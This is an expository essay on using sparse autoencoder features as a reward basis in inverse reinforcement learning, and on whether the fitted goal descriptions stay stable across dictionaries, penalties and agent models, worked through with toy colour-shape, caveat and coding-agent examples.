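# Are sparse autoencoder features stable enough to describe a network's goals?

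## Describing a network's goal as weights on learned features

A trained neural network often behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, and researchers have two techniques for inferring what that goal is. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they assume that an agent acts to collect reward and use its actions to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of parts, called features, many of which people can name. Researchers have begun to combine the two by fitting a reward function whose terms are SAE features, so that the fitted goal is a list of features with a weight on each. But the features depend on the SAE's size, the random seed used to start its training and how few features it may use at a time, so the list may describe the SAE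 as much as the network.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced such a list for chat models. They compared a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a learned stand-in for human ratings) and fitted a reward that would account for the difference. An SAE then split this reward into a "scorecard" of separate terms. In a test case where the model had come to favour long answers, 22 terms contributed unusually large amounts to the reward on the overlong examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each term using the text that activated the term most. Eight labels concerned verbose elaboration, six restatement, five unnecessary caveats and three list-like padding. An investigator using this scorecard would report that the model values elaboration and caveats.

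Suppose a colleague repeats the work on the same model and answers, but with an SAE twice as large or trained from another seed. The new scorecard might have a single broad term for long answers, none for restatement, and a term for legal disclaimers instead of caveats, so the colleague reports that the model values disclaimers. Readable labels will not settle which report is right. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a study of how SAEs vary with the seed, found that features can have plausible explanations yet not reappear when the SAE is retrained, and that even SAEs trained on a randomised model can score well on automatic tests of their labels. The two reports could describe different goals or the same goal using different features, or one of them could rest on features that arose by chance in training.

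### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

When a language model processes a word, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list known exceptions.

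*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than the activation has dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. This causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature present on the same input. The interference stays tolerable while few features are present at once.

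Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and so make a poor vocabulary. An SAE is an attempt to undo it. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into $m$ non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

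Each index $i$ refers to one latent. The latent is active when $f_i(x) > 0$, and it adds its decoder direction, the vector $d_i$, to the reconstruction. The dictionary is the set of all $m$ directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of latents active on one input, known as L0, was between 35 and 44 in all eight.

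Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum of directions fails to reproduce. The second is a penalty $S$ on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between the two. (Some designs add a third term to revive latents that never activate.) Neither term measures whether a latent matches a feature of the network. The investigator hopes that sparse, accurate reconstruction brings that match about.

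The original SAEs imposed sparsity with the L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i |f_i|$. They didn't penalize the number of active latents directly because that count has zero derivative almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it. The L1 penalty increases with the strength of each activation as well as the number of active latents, so latents come out weaker than they should, an effect known as shrinkage. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ proportionally longer. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

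TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, so the investigator chooses L0 directly, though a simple input then gets as many latents as a complicated one. (BatchTopK, a variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs and lets the number vary within it.) JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A latent whose encoder output exceeds the threshold passes at full strength, and anything lower becomes zero:

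$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0, \qquad z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

JumpReLU tends to reconstruct best at a given sparsity, but reaching a chosen L0 takes compute-intensive trial and error. Barez and colleagues find that no variant is best for every purpose, and that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Anyone training an SAE must therefore choose a size, a sparsity method, a sparsity level and a seed, and cannot tell from the loss which choice is right for describing a goal.

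### The reward and its two likelihoods

Given a dictionary, the simplest reward is a weighted sum of its latents:

$$r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, f_i(x)$$

The latents are the reward basis, the set of quantities that may appear in the reward. A positive $w_i$ means that the reward rises when latent $i$ is active. An investigator can fit the weights directly, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does for a model of human ratings, or derive them from a reward that is already linear in the activation, $r(x) = u \cdot x + b$. Replacing $x$ by its reconstruction gives $w_i = u \cdot d_i$, the dot product of the reward's direction and the latent's direction. Beigi and colleagues computed their scorecard this way. The substitution omits $u \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, the part of the reward that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error, so they added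 a term to the SAE's loss to keep that part small.

A reward that is linear in the activation is plausible for current models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They computed a utility for each task from these choices, then fitted a linear function of the activation to the utilities. On held-out tasks, the function's output correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The function's weights define a direction in activation space, and steering along it changed Gemma's choices. When they added the direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it on the other's, the probability of Gemma choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 at the negative end of the steering range to 0.99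 at the positive end. They did not use an SAE, but a reward over SAE latents would describe a direction like this one as a weighted list of latents.

Fitting weights to pairwise preferences usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option $a$ to option $b$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_a) - r(x_b))}}$$

A lead of one unit gives a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, a lead of two units 88 per cent. The likelihood of a set of choices is the product of these probabilities, and the investigator looks for the weights that make

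$$\log L(w) = \sum_{(a,b)} \log P(a \succ b)$$

as large as possible, where each pair lists the chosen option first.

Behaviour that unfolds over time needs a model of how an agent's actions follow from its reward. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a form of noisy optimality. Let $Q^*_w(s,a)$ be the total reward, with later reward discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on, when the weights are $w$. Then

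$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_w(s,a')\big)}$$

and the log-likelihood of an observed run of states and actions is

$$\log L(w) = \sum_t \Big[\beta\, Q^*_w(s_t,a_t) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_w(s_t,a')\big)\Big]$$

A large $\beta$ describes an agent that almost always takes the best action, while a $\beta$ near zero describes one that picks at random. The calculation takes more computation than for pairs, because every change to the weights changes $Q^*$ in every state. If there is only one decision, with two options and no later consequences, $Q^*$ is the reward, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

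Beigi and colleagues used a version suited to language models. It multiplies the old model's probability for an answer by the exponential of the reward (after dividing the reward by a constant), then rescales the result to get the trained model's probability. They trained their reward network to score one answer from the trained model above several from the old one. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared and doesn't have to be computed.

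Neither likelihood determines the reward uniquely. Adding a constant to $r$ does not change the preference between any two options, and doubling every weight while halving $\beta$ leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, under the usual models of behaviour, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Changing the dictionary adds to this existing uncertainty in IRL.

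### Why latents, and not a list drawn up by hand

IRL practitioners have traditionally chosen the reward's features by hand. For a driving agent, they might choose speed, distance from the lane's centre and closeness to other cars. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the chosen features inevitably miss things the demonstrator cared about. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward.

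With a neural network, the missing terms may be ones nobody would have thought of. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players and which no known human concept explains. Other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to people, and four leading grandmasters were able to learn them. A reward basis written by chess players beforehand would have had no terms for these concepts.

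Latents avoid this problem because they are learned from the network's own activity, so nobody has to guess them. But a person or language model still has to name each latent, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that a familiar word such as "sentiment" can lead readers to assume that the machine's version matches their own. In the scorecard for long answers, "unnecessary caveats" is GPT-4o's summary of some text. That summary is a hypothesis about the latent, and the weight applies to the latent whether or not the hypothesis is right.

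### Canonical units

If SAEs always converged on the same latents, the two investigators could not have disagreed. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variations on it), complete (it contains every feature needed) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). If the set were unique, everyone who fits a reward to the same network would use the same terms. If it were complete, the reward basis would cover everything the network pursues. If its units were atomic, no weight would be a blend of several weights on finer features, which might even have opposite signs.

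Before SAEs, interpretability researchers looked for such units in single neurons and in attention heads (the components that move information between words). They gave up on neurons because so many responded to unrelated things. Superposition offered an explanation, and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented it as the challenge to resolve before the field could achieve its larger ambitions. Neuroscience and signal processing already had a remedy, sparse decomposition. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field had found that sparse decompositions of natural images resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They reasoned that if features are sparse directions, a search for directions that rebuild every activation sparsely may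 recover the network's own features. The same year, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* described the decomposition of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reach a set of "true features".

Leask and colleagues tested that conjecture and found evidence against it. By 2026 Barez and colleagues were advising researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". An approximate decomposition may be good enough for many purposes, but whether it is good enough for stating a network's goal depends on what the statement is supposed to mean.

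### Values, terms and predictions

"The network has this goal" can be a claim about the reward's values on inputs, about its named terms and their weights, or about what the network will do in situations not yet observed. A toy example that Leask and colleagues use for another purpose shows how these claims differ. A network represents circles, squares and triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary has nine, one for each combination, and is sparser because it represents a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

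Suppose an agent built on this network gets 2 units of reward for anything blue and 1 for anything square. Two investigators know its reward for every combination except the blue triangle, which has never come up. Each fits weights over one of the dictionaries, with a mild preference for weights of zero.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that fit the data | blue 2, square 1, others 0 | blue square 3, blue circle 2, red square 1, green square 1, others 0 |
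| Value of a blue square | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for a blue triangle | 2 | 0 |

The two investigators' rewards assign the same values to everything observed, but they describe the goal differently. One investigator reports a liking for blue, and the other reports four separate likings, the largest for blue squares. The rewards also predict different values for a blue triangle. The second investigator's nine latents include one for blue triangles, but it was never active in the data, so the likelihood does not depend on its weight, which stays at zero. One more observation would settle which prediction is right, but the second investigator could then set that weight to 2 and fit everything again. Choosing between the two descriptions requires finding out whether the network computes with colour and shape separately or with their combinations.

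Values are the easiest of the three to check, and most of the encouraging evidence concerns them. For each of five training rewards, Beigi and colleagues recovered a reward from the model's behaviour, and it correlated with the original at 0.86 to 0.91. Those figures are for the reward network before the SAE split it into 22 terms, so they are good evidence that the total is right but no evidence about the individual terms. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim instead for a reward that "supports stable, feature-level attributions and interventions". Training a second dictionary tests whether the terms are stable in this way.

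Naming the terms makes the strongest claim, because it implies that the network computes with the named features. Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. The names are still the reason to describe a goal this way, because a safety team that reads "values unnecessary caveats" will expect caveats in both medical and legal answers and will know what to train against.

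Predictions can fail even when the values are right and no SAE is involved. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is harmless if the fitted reward is used only in the environment it was learned from, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a partial remedy, a 2022 proof that transfer is guaranteed, even if the reward is not fully identified, when the data come from environments whose dynamics are linearly independent (roughly, none is a blend of the others). It is unclear what set of environments would meet this condition for a chat model.

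In the preference study by Gilg and colleagues, predictions degraded only modestly on a topic left out of the fit, where the correlation fell to about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. They degraded much more when a prompt gave Gemma an "evil" persona. The utilities measured under that persona correlated at −0.15 with the model's ordinary ones, so using the ordinary utilities as predictions would have been worse than guessing. The linear function fitted to the ordinary model still predicted the new utilities when applied to activations under the new prompt, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24.

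## How a change of dictionary changes the fitted reward

Two investigators who fit rewards to the same network over different dictionaries will get different lists of weights. How much of one list carries over to the other depends on how the two sets of latents are related, and the easiest relation to analyse is an exact linear one. Write $f(x)$ for the latent activations in dictionary A and $f'(x)$ for those in dictionary B, and suppose that a single invertible matrix $M$ gives $f'(x) = M f(x)$ on every input. If the reward fitted over A has weights $w$, then

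$$r(x) = w^\top f(x) = w^\top M^{-1} f'(x) = (M^{-\top} w)^\top f'(x)$$

The weights $w' = M^{-\top} w$ therefore define the same reward over B. Every choice probability and the likelihood of the data stay the same because each input keeps its value, though $w'$ differs from $w$ and can differ a great deal.

Suppose dictionary A has one latent for legal caveats and another for medical caveats, while B has one latent for caveats of either kind and another for medical ones. If A's activations are $f_1$ and $f_2$, then B's are $f'_1 = f_1 + f_2$ and $f'_2 = f_2$. The fitted reward over A is 2 for a legal caveat and 1 for a medical one. The formula then gives a reward over B of 2 for any caveat and a further −1 if the caveat is medical. Under both rewards, a legal caveat scores 2 and a medical caveat scores 1.

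The medical latent's weight changes sign between the dictionaries, even though the latent is active on the same inputs at the same strength in both. In A, the weight measures the value of a medical caveat, while in B it measures how that value differs from the value of caveats in general. Coefficients in an ordinary regression behave the same way when someone adds or swaps a variable. An investigator would therefore be wrong to conclude from B's weight of −1 that the model dislikes medical caveats, even though the weight was calculated correctly.

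### Weights from a reward that is linear in the activation

Some rewards do not need fitting over the latents at all. A reward that is linear in the activation, $r(x) = u \cdot x$, already gives latent $i$ the weight $u \cdot d_i$, as in the scorecard of Beigi and colleagues. With $e$ for the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the full equation is

$$u \cdot x = u \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i (u \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x) + u \cdot e$$

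The first term on the right is a constant, so it cancels in any comparison between two inputs. The last term is the part of the reward that the latents miss. The equation holds for every dictionary, regardless of its size, seed, sparsity or how nonlinear its encoder is. Subtracting one dictionary's equation from another's shows that their weighted sums differ only by a constant and by $u \cdot (e' - e)$. The two sums therefore agree, apart from the constant, to the extent that both SAEs reconstruct the part of the activation lying along $u$.

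The identity also explains why the sign changes in the caveat example. For B to give the same reconstruction as A, its medical latent must have the decoder direction $d_2 - d_1$, the medical direction minus the legal one. (Rescaling this direction to length one would change the size of the weight but not its sign.) Two latents that are active on exactly the same inputs can have different decoder directions and different weights. But latents with the same decoder direction have the same weight, whatever else the two dictionaries contain. Someone checking whether a term of the reward reappears in a second dictionary should therefore compare decoder directions as well as the texts that activate the latents.

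A list made this way is usually long. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's activations, a randomly chosen direction has a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude with a unit-length $u$, so nearly all the latents in a dictionary of 98,304 would get some weight, mostly small. The investigator has to choose a cut-off to get a readable scorecard, and a broad latent above the cut-off in one dictionary may correspond to several narrow latents below it in another.

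### Latents are not linear

The matrix $M$ was a simplification. Real latents pass through a nonlinear encoder, so two trained SAEs will not usually be exact linear recombinations of each other. Suppose two JumpReLU dictionaries contain the same direction, but the latent's threshold is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the encoder's output before thresholding is 1.0, both latents equal 1.0. If it is 0.6, the first latent equals 0.6 and the second equals 0. If this is the only latent involved, no weight on the second can reproduce the reward on that input, because the weight is multiplied by 0.

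A reward fitted over a dictionary is a weighted sum of its latents, so two dictionaries generally allow different sets of rewards. Fitting the weights freely also allows far more rewards than projecting a direction does. A linear reward over GPT-2 Small's activations has 768 adjustable numbers, whereas a reward fitted over the largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on them has 98,304. Some of the extra rewards are nonlinear functions of the activation, which can help if the network's goal is nonlinear. But the rewards that two dictionaries share are roughly the linear ones, so whether an investigator can state a nonlinear goal at all depends on which SAE they trained.

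### Too few comparisons, and the priors that fill the gap

Even within one dictionary, the data usually leave most of the weights undetermined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between options $a$ and $b$ depends on the weights only through $w \cdot (f(a) - f(b))$, so each comparison constrains one direction in the space of weights. The preference study by Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks. If each task supplies one list of latent activations, comparisons among them constrain at most 5,999 directions, no matter how many times the model chooses. With a dictionary of 98,304 latents, at least 92,305 directions would remain unconstrained. If a latent is equally active on both options in every comparison, it doesn't affect the predicted choices, so the data don't constrain its weight. When an investigator compares only answers to the same prompt, this happens to every latent that responds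 to the prompt alone.

Investigators must then use something other than the data to choose among the weights. They commonly subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, either $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$ (an L2 penalty) or $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ (an L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero). In Bayesian terms, both are priors centred on zero. With either penalty, the same reward can be penalised differently in different dictionaries. If $f' = Mf$, the L2 penalty is the same in both dictionaries for every reward only when $M$ is a rotation or reflection. The L1 penalty is the same only when $M$ reorders the latents, possibly flipping some of their signs. SAE latents are never negative, so between two SAEs this leaves only reordering. Even rescaling a single latent changes the penalty. If its activations double, half the weight gives the same contribution, and its L2 penalty falls to a quarter.

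The two caveat dictionaries can lead to different predictions. Suppose the data contain legal caveats, each worth 1, and no medical ones. Over A, the smallest weights that fit are 1 for legal and 0 for medical, so the fitted reward predicts 0 for a medical caveat. Over B, the smallest weights are 1 for any caveat and 0 for the extra medical term, so the fitted reward predicts 1. Both fits use the same data and the same penalty, and the two dictionaries can express the same rewards. The predictions differ because a preference that takes one term over one dictionary takes two over the other.

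Researchers in IRL have used simplicity to choose between rewards before. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) considered rewards that vary over time and looked for the one that fits an agent's policy with the fewest features, without specifying the features beforehand. They wrote the reward at time $t$ as $U\alpha_t$, where the columns of $U$ are the unknown features and $\alpha_t$ holds their weights, and searched for it by minimising a matrix's rank. But $U\alpha_t = (UM^{-1})(M\alpha_t)$ for any invertible $M$, so different features can give the same reward. Minimising the rank can therefore show how many features the reward needs, but not which ones.

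### Colours and shapes in full

The colours-and-shapes example from Leask and colleagues shows all of these effects at once. One dictionary has six latents and the other has nine composites. The agent again gets 2 for anything blue and 1 for anything square, but we assume for now that an investigator can measure the reward of each combination directly.

Each colour or shape latent is the sum of three composites. For example, "blue" is active whenever "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle" is. Any reward over the six colour and shape latents can therefore be written over the nine composites, by giving each composite its colour's weight plus its shape's weight. The six-latent fit has two nonzero weights, 2 for blue and 1 for square. The nine-latent fit gives every object the same reward but has five nonzero weights: 3 for blue squares, 2 each for blue circles and blue triangles, and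 1 each for red and green squares.

Even with all nine values known, the six weights are not unique. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so adding 1 to every colour weight and subtracting 1 from every shape weight leaves each object's value unchanged. The same goal can therefore be written as blue 3, red 1, green 1, circle −1, triangle −1. An L1 penalty selects the two-term version, because its absolute weights sum to 3 rather than 7. An L2 penalty selects a version with all six weights nonzero, with about 1.83 for blue, 1.17 for square, −0.17 for red and green, and 0.17 for circle and triangle. The claim that this agent cares about two things thus depends on the penalty as well as the dictionary.

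Suppose that green squares never occur in the data. Every reward over the six latents is additive in colour and shape. Whatever the prior, the fitted reward must therefore give a green square the green circle's value plus the difference between a red square and a red circle, which is $0 + (1 - 0) = 1$. Over the nine latents, a prior centred on zero makes the prediction 0, as it did for the blue triangle.

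This prediction of zero requires the investigator to know where the zero of the reward is, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal. With comparisons alone, the values in the nine-latent fit can all shift up or down together, and an L2 penalty places the unseen combination at the average of the other eight. That average happens to be correct for green squares, at 1, but it would be 0.875 for the blue triangles left out in the earlier version of this example, whose correct value is 2. The six-latent fit gets both cases right because it uses only differences.

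The identity $w_i = u \cdot d_i$ can supply a weight for green squares even though the preference data contain none. Suppose the network represents an object as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and the SAE saw green squares in training. Its decoder direction for green squares is then the green direction plus the square direction, and projecting $u$ onto it gives $0 + 1 = 1$. So an investigator who first fits a linear reward to the activations, as Gilg and colleagues did, and then writes it in terms of the latents gets the same prediction from both dictionaries. The penalty in such a fit applies to $u$, which does not depend on any SAE. The lists still differ, with two terms in one and five in the other, but they give the same predictions.

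This procedure excludes the nonlinear rewards. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else. This reward can be written with a single weight over nine latents, but it can't be written over six. An additive reward must add the same amount for changing a circle to a square whether the object is blue or red, and here the change adds 1 for blue objects and 0 for red ones. The table gives the agent's reward for each combination, with the least-squares fit over six latents in brackets.

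| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 (0.56) | 0 (0.22) | 0 (0.22) |
| Red | 0 (0.22) | 0 (−0.11) | 0 (−0.11) |
| Green | 0 (0.22) | 0 (−0.11) | 0 (−0.11) |

An investigator with only the six-latent dictionary would report that the agent has an equal, moderate liking for blue and for square, and would expect it to choose a red square over a red circle, though it is indifferent between them. A linear reward over the activations fails in the same way if the network adds colour and shape directions together. Neither dictionary is safer in general, because the coarse one extrapolates correctly for an agent that likes blue things and square things, and the fine one for an agent that likes only blue squares.

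### What a perfect dictionary would leave open

Even if someone found the canonical dictionary and nobody could dispute the latents, IRL from behaviour over time would not give a unique reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) considered rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that depend on the state, the action and the next state. They proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, even with unlimited data and a known $\beta$.

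Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state (with zero for states that end the episode) and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where the run began, and the agent's choices can't affect that.

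Suppose a coding agent has just finished a program. It can submit the program immediately or run tests first, and submitting ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the state "tested but not submitted" have a potential of 10.

| | Submit untested | Run tests | Submit after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | −9 |

Under the plain reward, submitting at once is worth 1 and testing first is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Under the shaped reward, testing first is worth $9 + 0.9 \times (-9) = 0.9$. With $\beta = 1$, both rewards give a 52 per cent chance of submitting at once, so we could not tell them apart however long we watched this agent. But the plain reward describes an agent that simply wants to submit its work, while the shaped reward describes one that strongly likes running tests and strongly dislikes submitting tested code.

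The plain and shaped rewards also give different predictions when the discount rate changes. If the agent discounts the future at 0.8 instead of 0.9, testing first is worth 0.8 under the plain reward and 1.8 under the shaped one, so only the shaped reward predicts that the agent will usually test. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to explain why a reward learned at one discount rate may not transfer to another.

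S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose reviewers accept 90 per cent of the agent's submissions and reject the rest. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1. So does a reward of 0 for acceptance and 10 for rejection, since $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$. The agent acts the same under both, but only the second would lead a reader to conclude that it wants its work rejected. If the reviewers start rejecting half of all submissions, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 5.

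This ambiguity can reverse a prediction. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which an agent that tries to move right slips, going right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. They give two rewards that are equivalent on this grid, both favouring moves to the right. If the agent stops slipping, one reward favours moving right and the other favours moving left. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the next-state probabilities have changed, S′-redistribution can give the new expected reward any value.

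Preference data can determine the reward more fully than observed behaviour can. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward of every possible transition can be recovered if an investigator can ask for comparisons between arbitrary fragments of a run and the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. In the coding example, comparing "run tests" on its own with doing nothing would separate a reward of 9 from a reward of 0. Comparisons between complete runs could not distinguish the plain and shaped rewards, because both give the same total for each complete run. Full recovery also depends on the choices being noisy. The investigator can then infer the size of a difference in reward from how often the agent prefers one fragment, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order.

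### Whether a restricted basis removes the ambiguity

A dictionary restricts the reward to weighted sums of its latents, which can rule out some of the alternative rewards. S′-redistribution is the easier kind of alternative to remove. Skalse and colleagues note that it disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and the action, because there is then nothing to redistribute between outcomes. Latents satisfy this condition if they are computed when the network makes its choice, before the outcome is known, but not if they are computed from the outcome afterwards.

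Potential shaping is harder to exclude. The added term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ depends on the next state, but in an environment without randomness the state and action determine the next state, so every form of shaping remains possible. Text generation is such an environment if each action is the choice of a word and the next state is the text so far plus that word. Skalse and Abate point out that in environments with randomness, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can combine into a change that depends only on state and action, by replacing $\Phi(s')$ with its average over possible next states. Checking separately whether each kind of change is possible can therefore miss some of the ambiguity.

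What a basis has to do is exclude every shaping term from the weighted sums of its latents. The coding agent shows how the size of the dictionary affects this. Suppose a small dictionary has just two latents for its actions, "submits" with weight $a$ and "runs tests" with weight $b$. The observed behaviour shows that submitting at once is better than testing first by 0.1, so

$$a - (b + 0.9a) = 0.1$$

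The shaped reward in the table is no longer available, because it gives tested and untested submissions different values. Several rewards still fit, including $a = 1, b = 0$ and $a = 2, b = 0.1$. Even $a = -1, b = -0.2$ fits, although it describes an agent that dislikes submitting. The fit now leaves one number free, while the full table left two.

If a larger dictionary replaces "submits" with separate latents for tested and untested submissions, the fitted reward regains its second free parameter, and the shaped reward is possible again. Splitting the latent makes the goal harder to identify, even though the behaviour is the same and nobody disputes the latents in either dictionary.

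Observing an agent with the same reward under other conditions helps to pin down the weights, especially with the small dictionary. Suppose the investigator also sees the agent act with a discount rate of 0.8 and finds that submitting at once is better by 0.2. This gives the equation $a - (b + 0.8a) = 0.2$, which together with the old one has a single solution, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. With three latents, the two observations show only that a tested submission is worth 1 and that an untested one is worth 1 more than running the tests, so the weight on running tests could still be anything.

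Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for agents whose behaviour balances reward against randomness. Observing one such agent leaves the reward undetermined by one free number per state. Observing two agents that share a reward but differ in their discount rate or environment determines the reward up to a constant, if a matrix built from their environments has high enough rank. When the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ given features, the features enter the matrix as extra columns. If some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the required rank becomes $2|\mathcal{S}| + d - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Otherwise, the required rank is one higher and the reward is recovered exactly. A smaller set of features makes the reward easier to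 identify.

The theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others over all states and actions. A dictionary with more latents than there are state–action pairs cannot meet this condition. A dictionary with exactly as many independent latents as pairs meets it but does not restrict the reward, because any reward can be written as a weighted sum of those latents. Rolland and colleagues also show that some rewards cannot be identified however many agents one observes. If part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, an unrestricted reward cannot be identified even up to a constant. For example, if an agent cannot influence the weather, its behavior does not show whether it likes rain.

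Limiting the form of the reward can reduce the ambiguity without removing it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose actions affect the state linearly and whose rewards are quadratic. Restricting the reward to quadratics still left three free coefficients. They found that an action-independent reward is unique if one exists, and that two agents with different discount rates are enough to identify a quadratic reward up to a constant.

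Skalse and Abate stress that all such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. In the coding example, the small dictionary gave the right answer because the agent values tested and untested submissions equally. If it valued them differently, the two equations would still have a single solution, but that solution would be wrong. A small dictionary can therefore make a fitted goal look well determined when the dictionary cannot represent the true goal. Watching the agent at more discount rates would not reveal the mistake, because the same two wrong weights reproduce its choices at every rate. A direct comparison between submitting a tested program and submitting an untested one would reveal it, because the small dictionary must assign both the same value and this agent does not.

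### When the model of the agent is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the investigator knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. For a trained network, the investigator has to guess. A chat model, for example, has no specified discount rate to look up, and it may not behave as though it has a fixed one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. They measured the difference between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking), where unrelated rewards score about 0.5.

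A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless, since the fitted reward still ranks policies exactly as the true one does. But an error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the fitted reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. So can a small error in the environment's transition probabilities.

A tiny error in the assumed discount rate can make the fitted reward predict the wrong choice. Suppose the coding agent has the plain reward and a discount rate of 0.899, and the investigator assumes 0.9. Some of the rewards that fit its behaviour have a potential of 1,000 on the tested state. The shaping cancels exactly at the assumed rate, but at the real rate it leaves a surplus of $(0.9 - 0.899) \times 1{,}000 = 1$ in favour of testing first. That is about ten times the agent's actual preference for submitting at once, so the fitted reward wrongly predicts that the agent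 will test first. Halving the error in the discount rate doesn't help, because doubling the potential restores the surplus.

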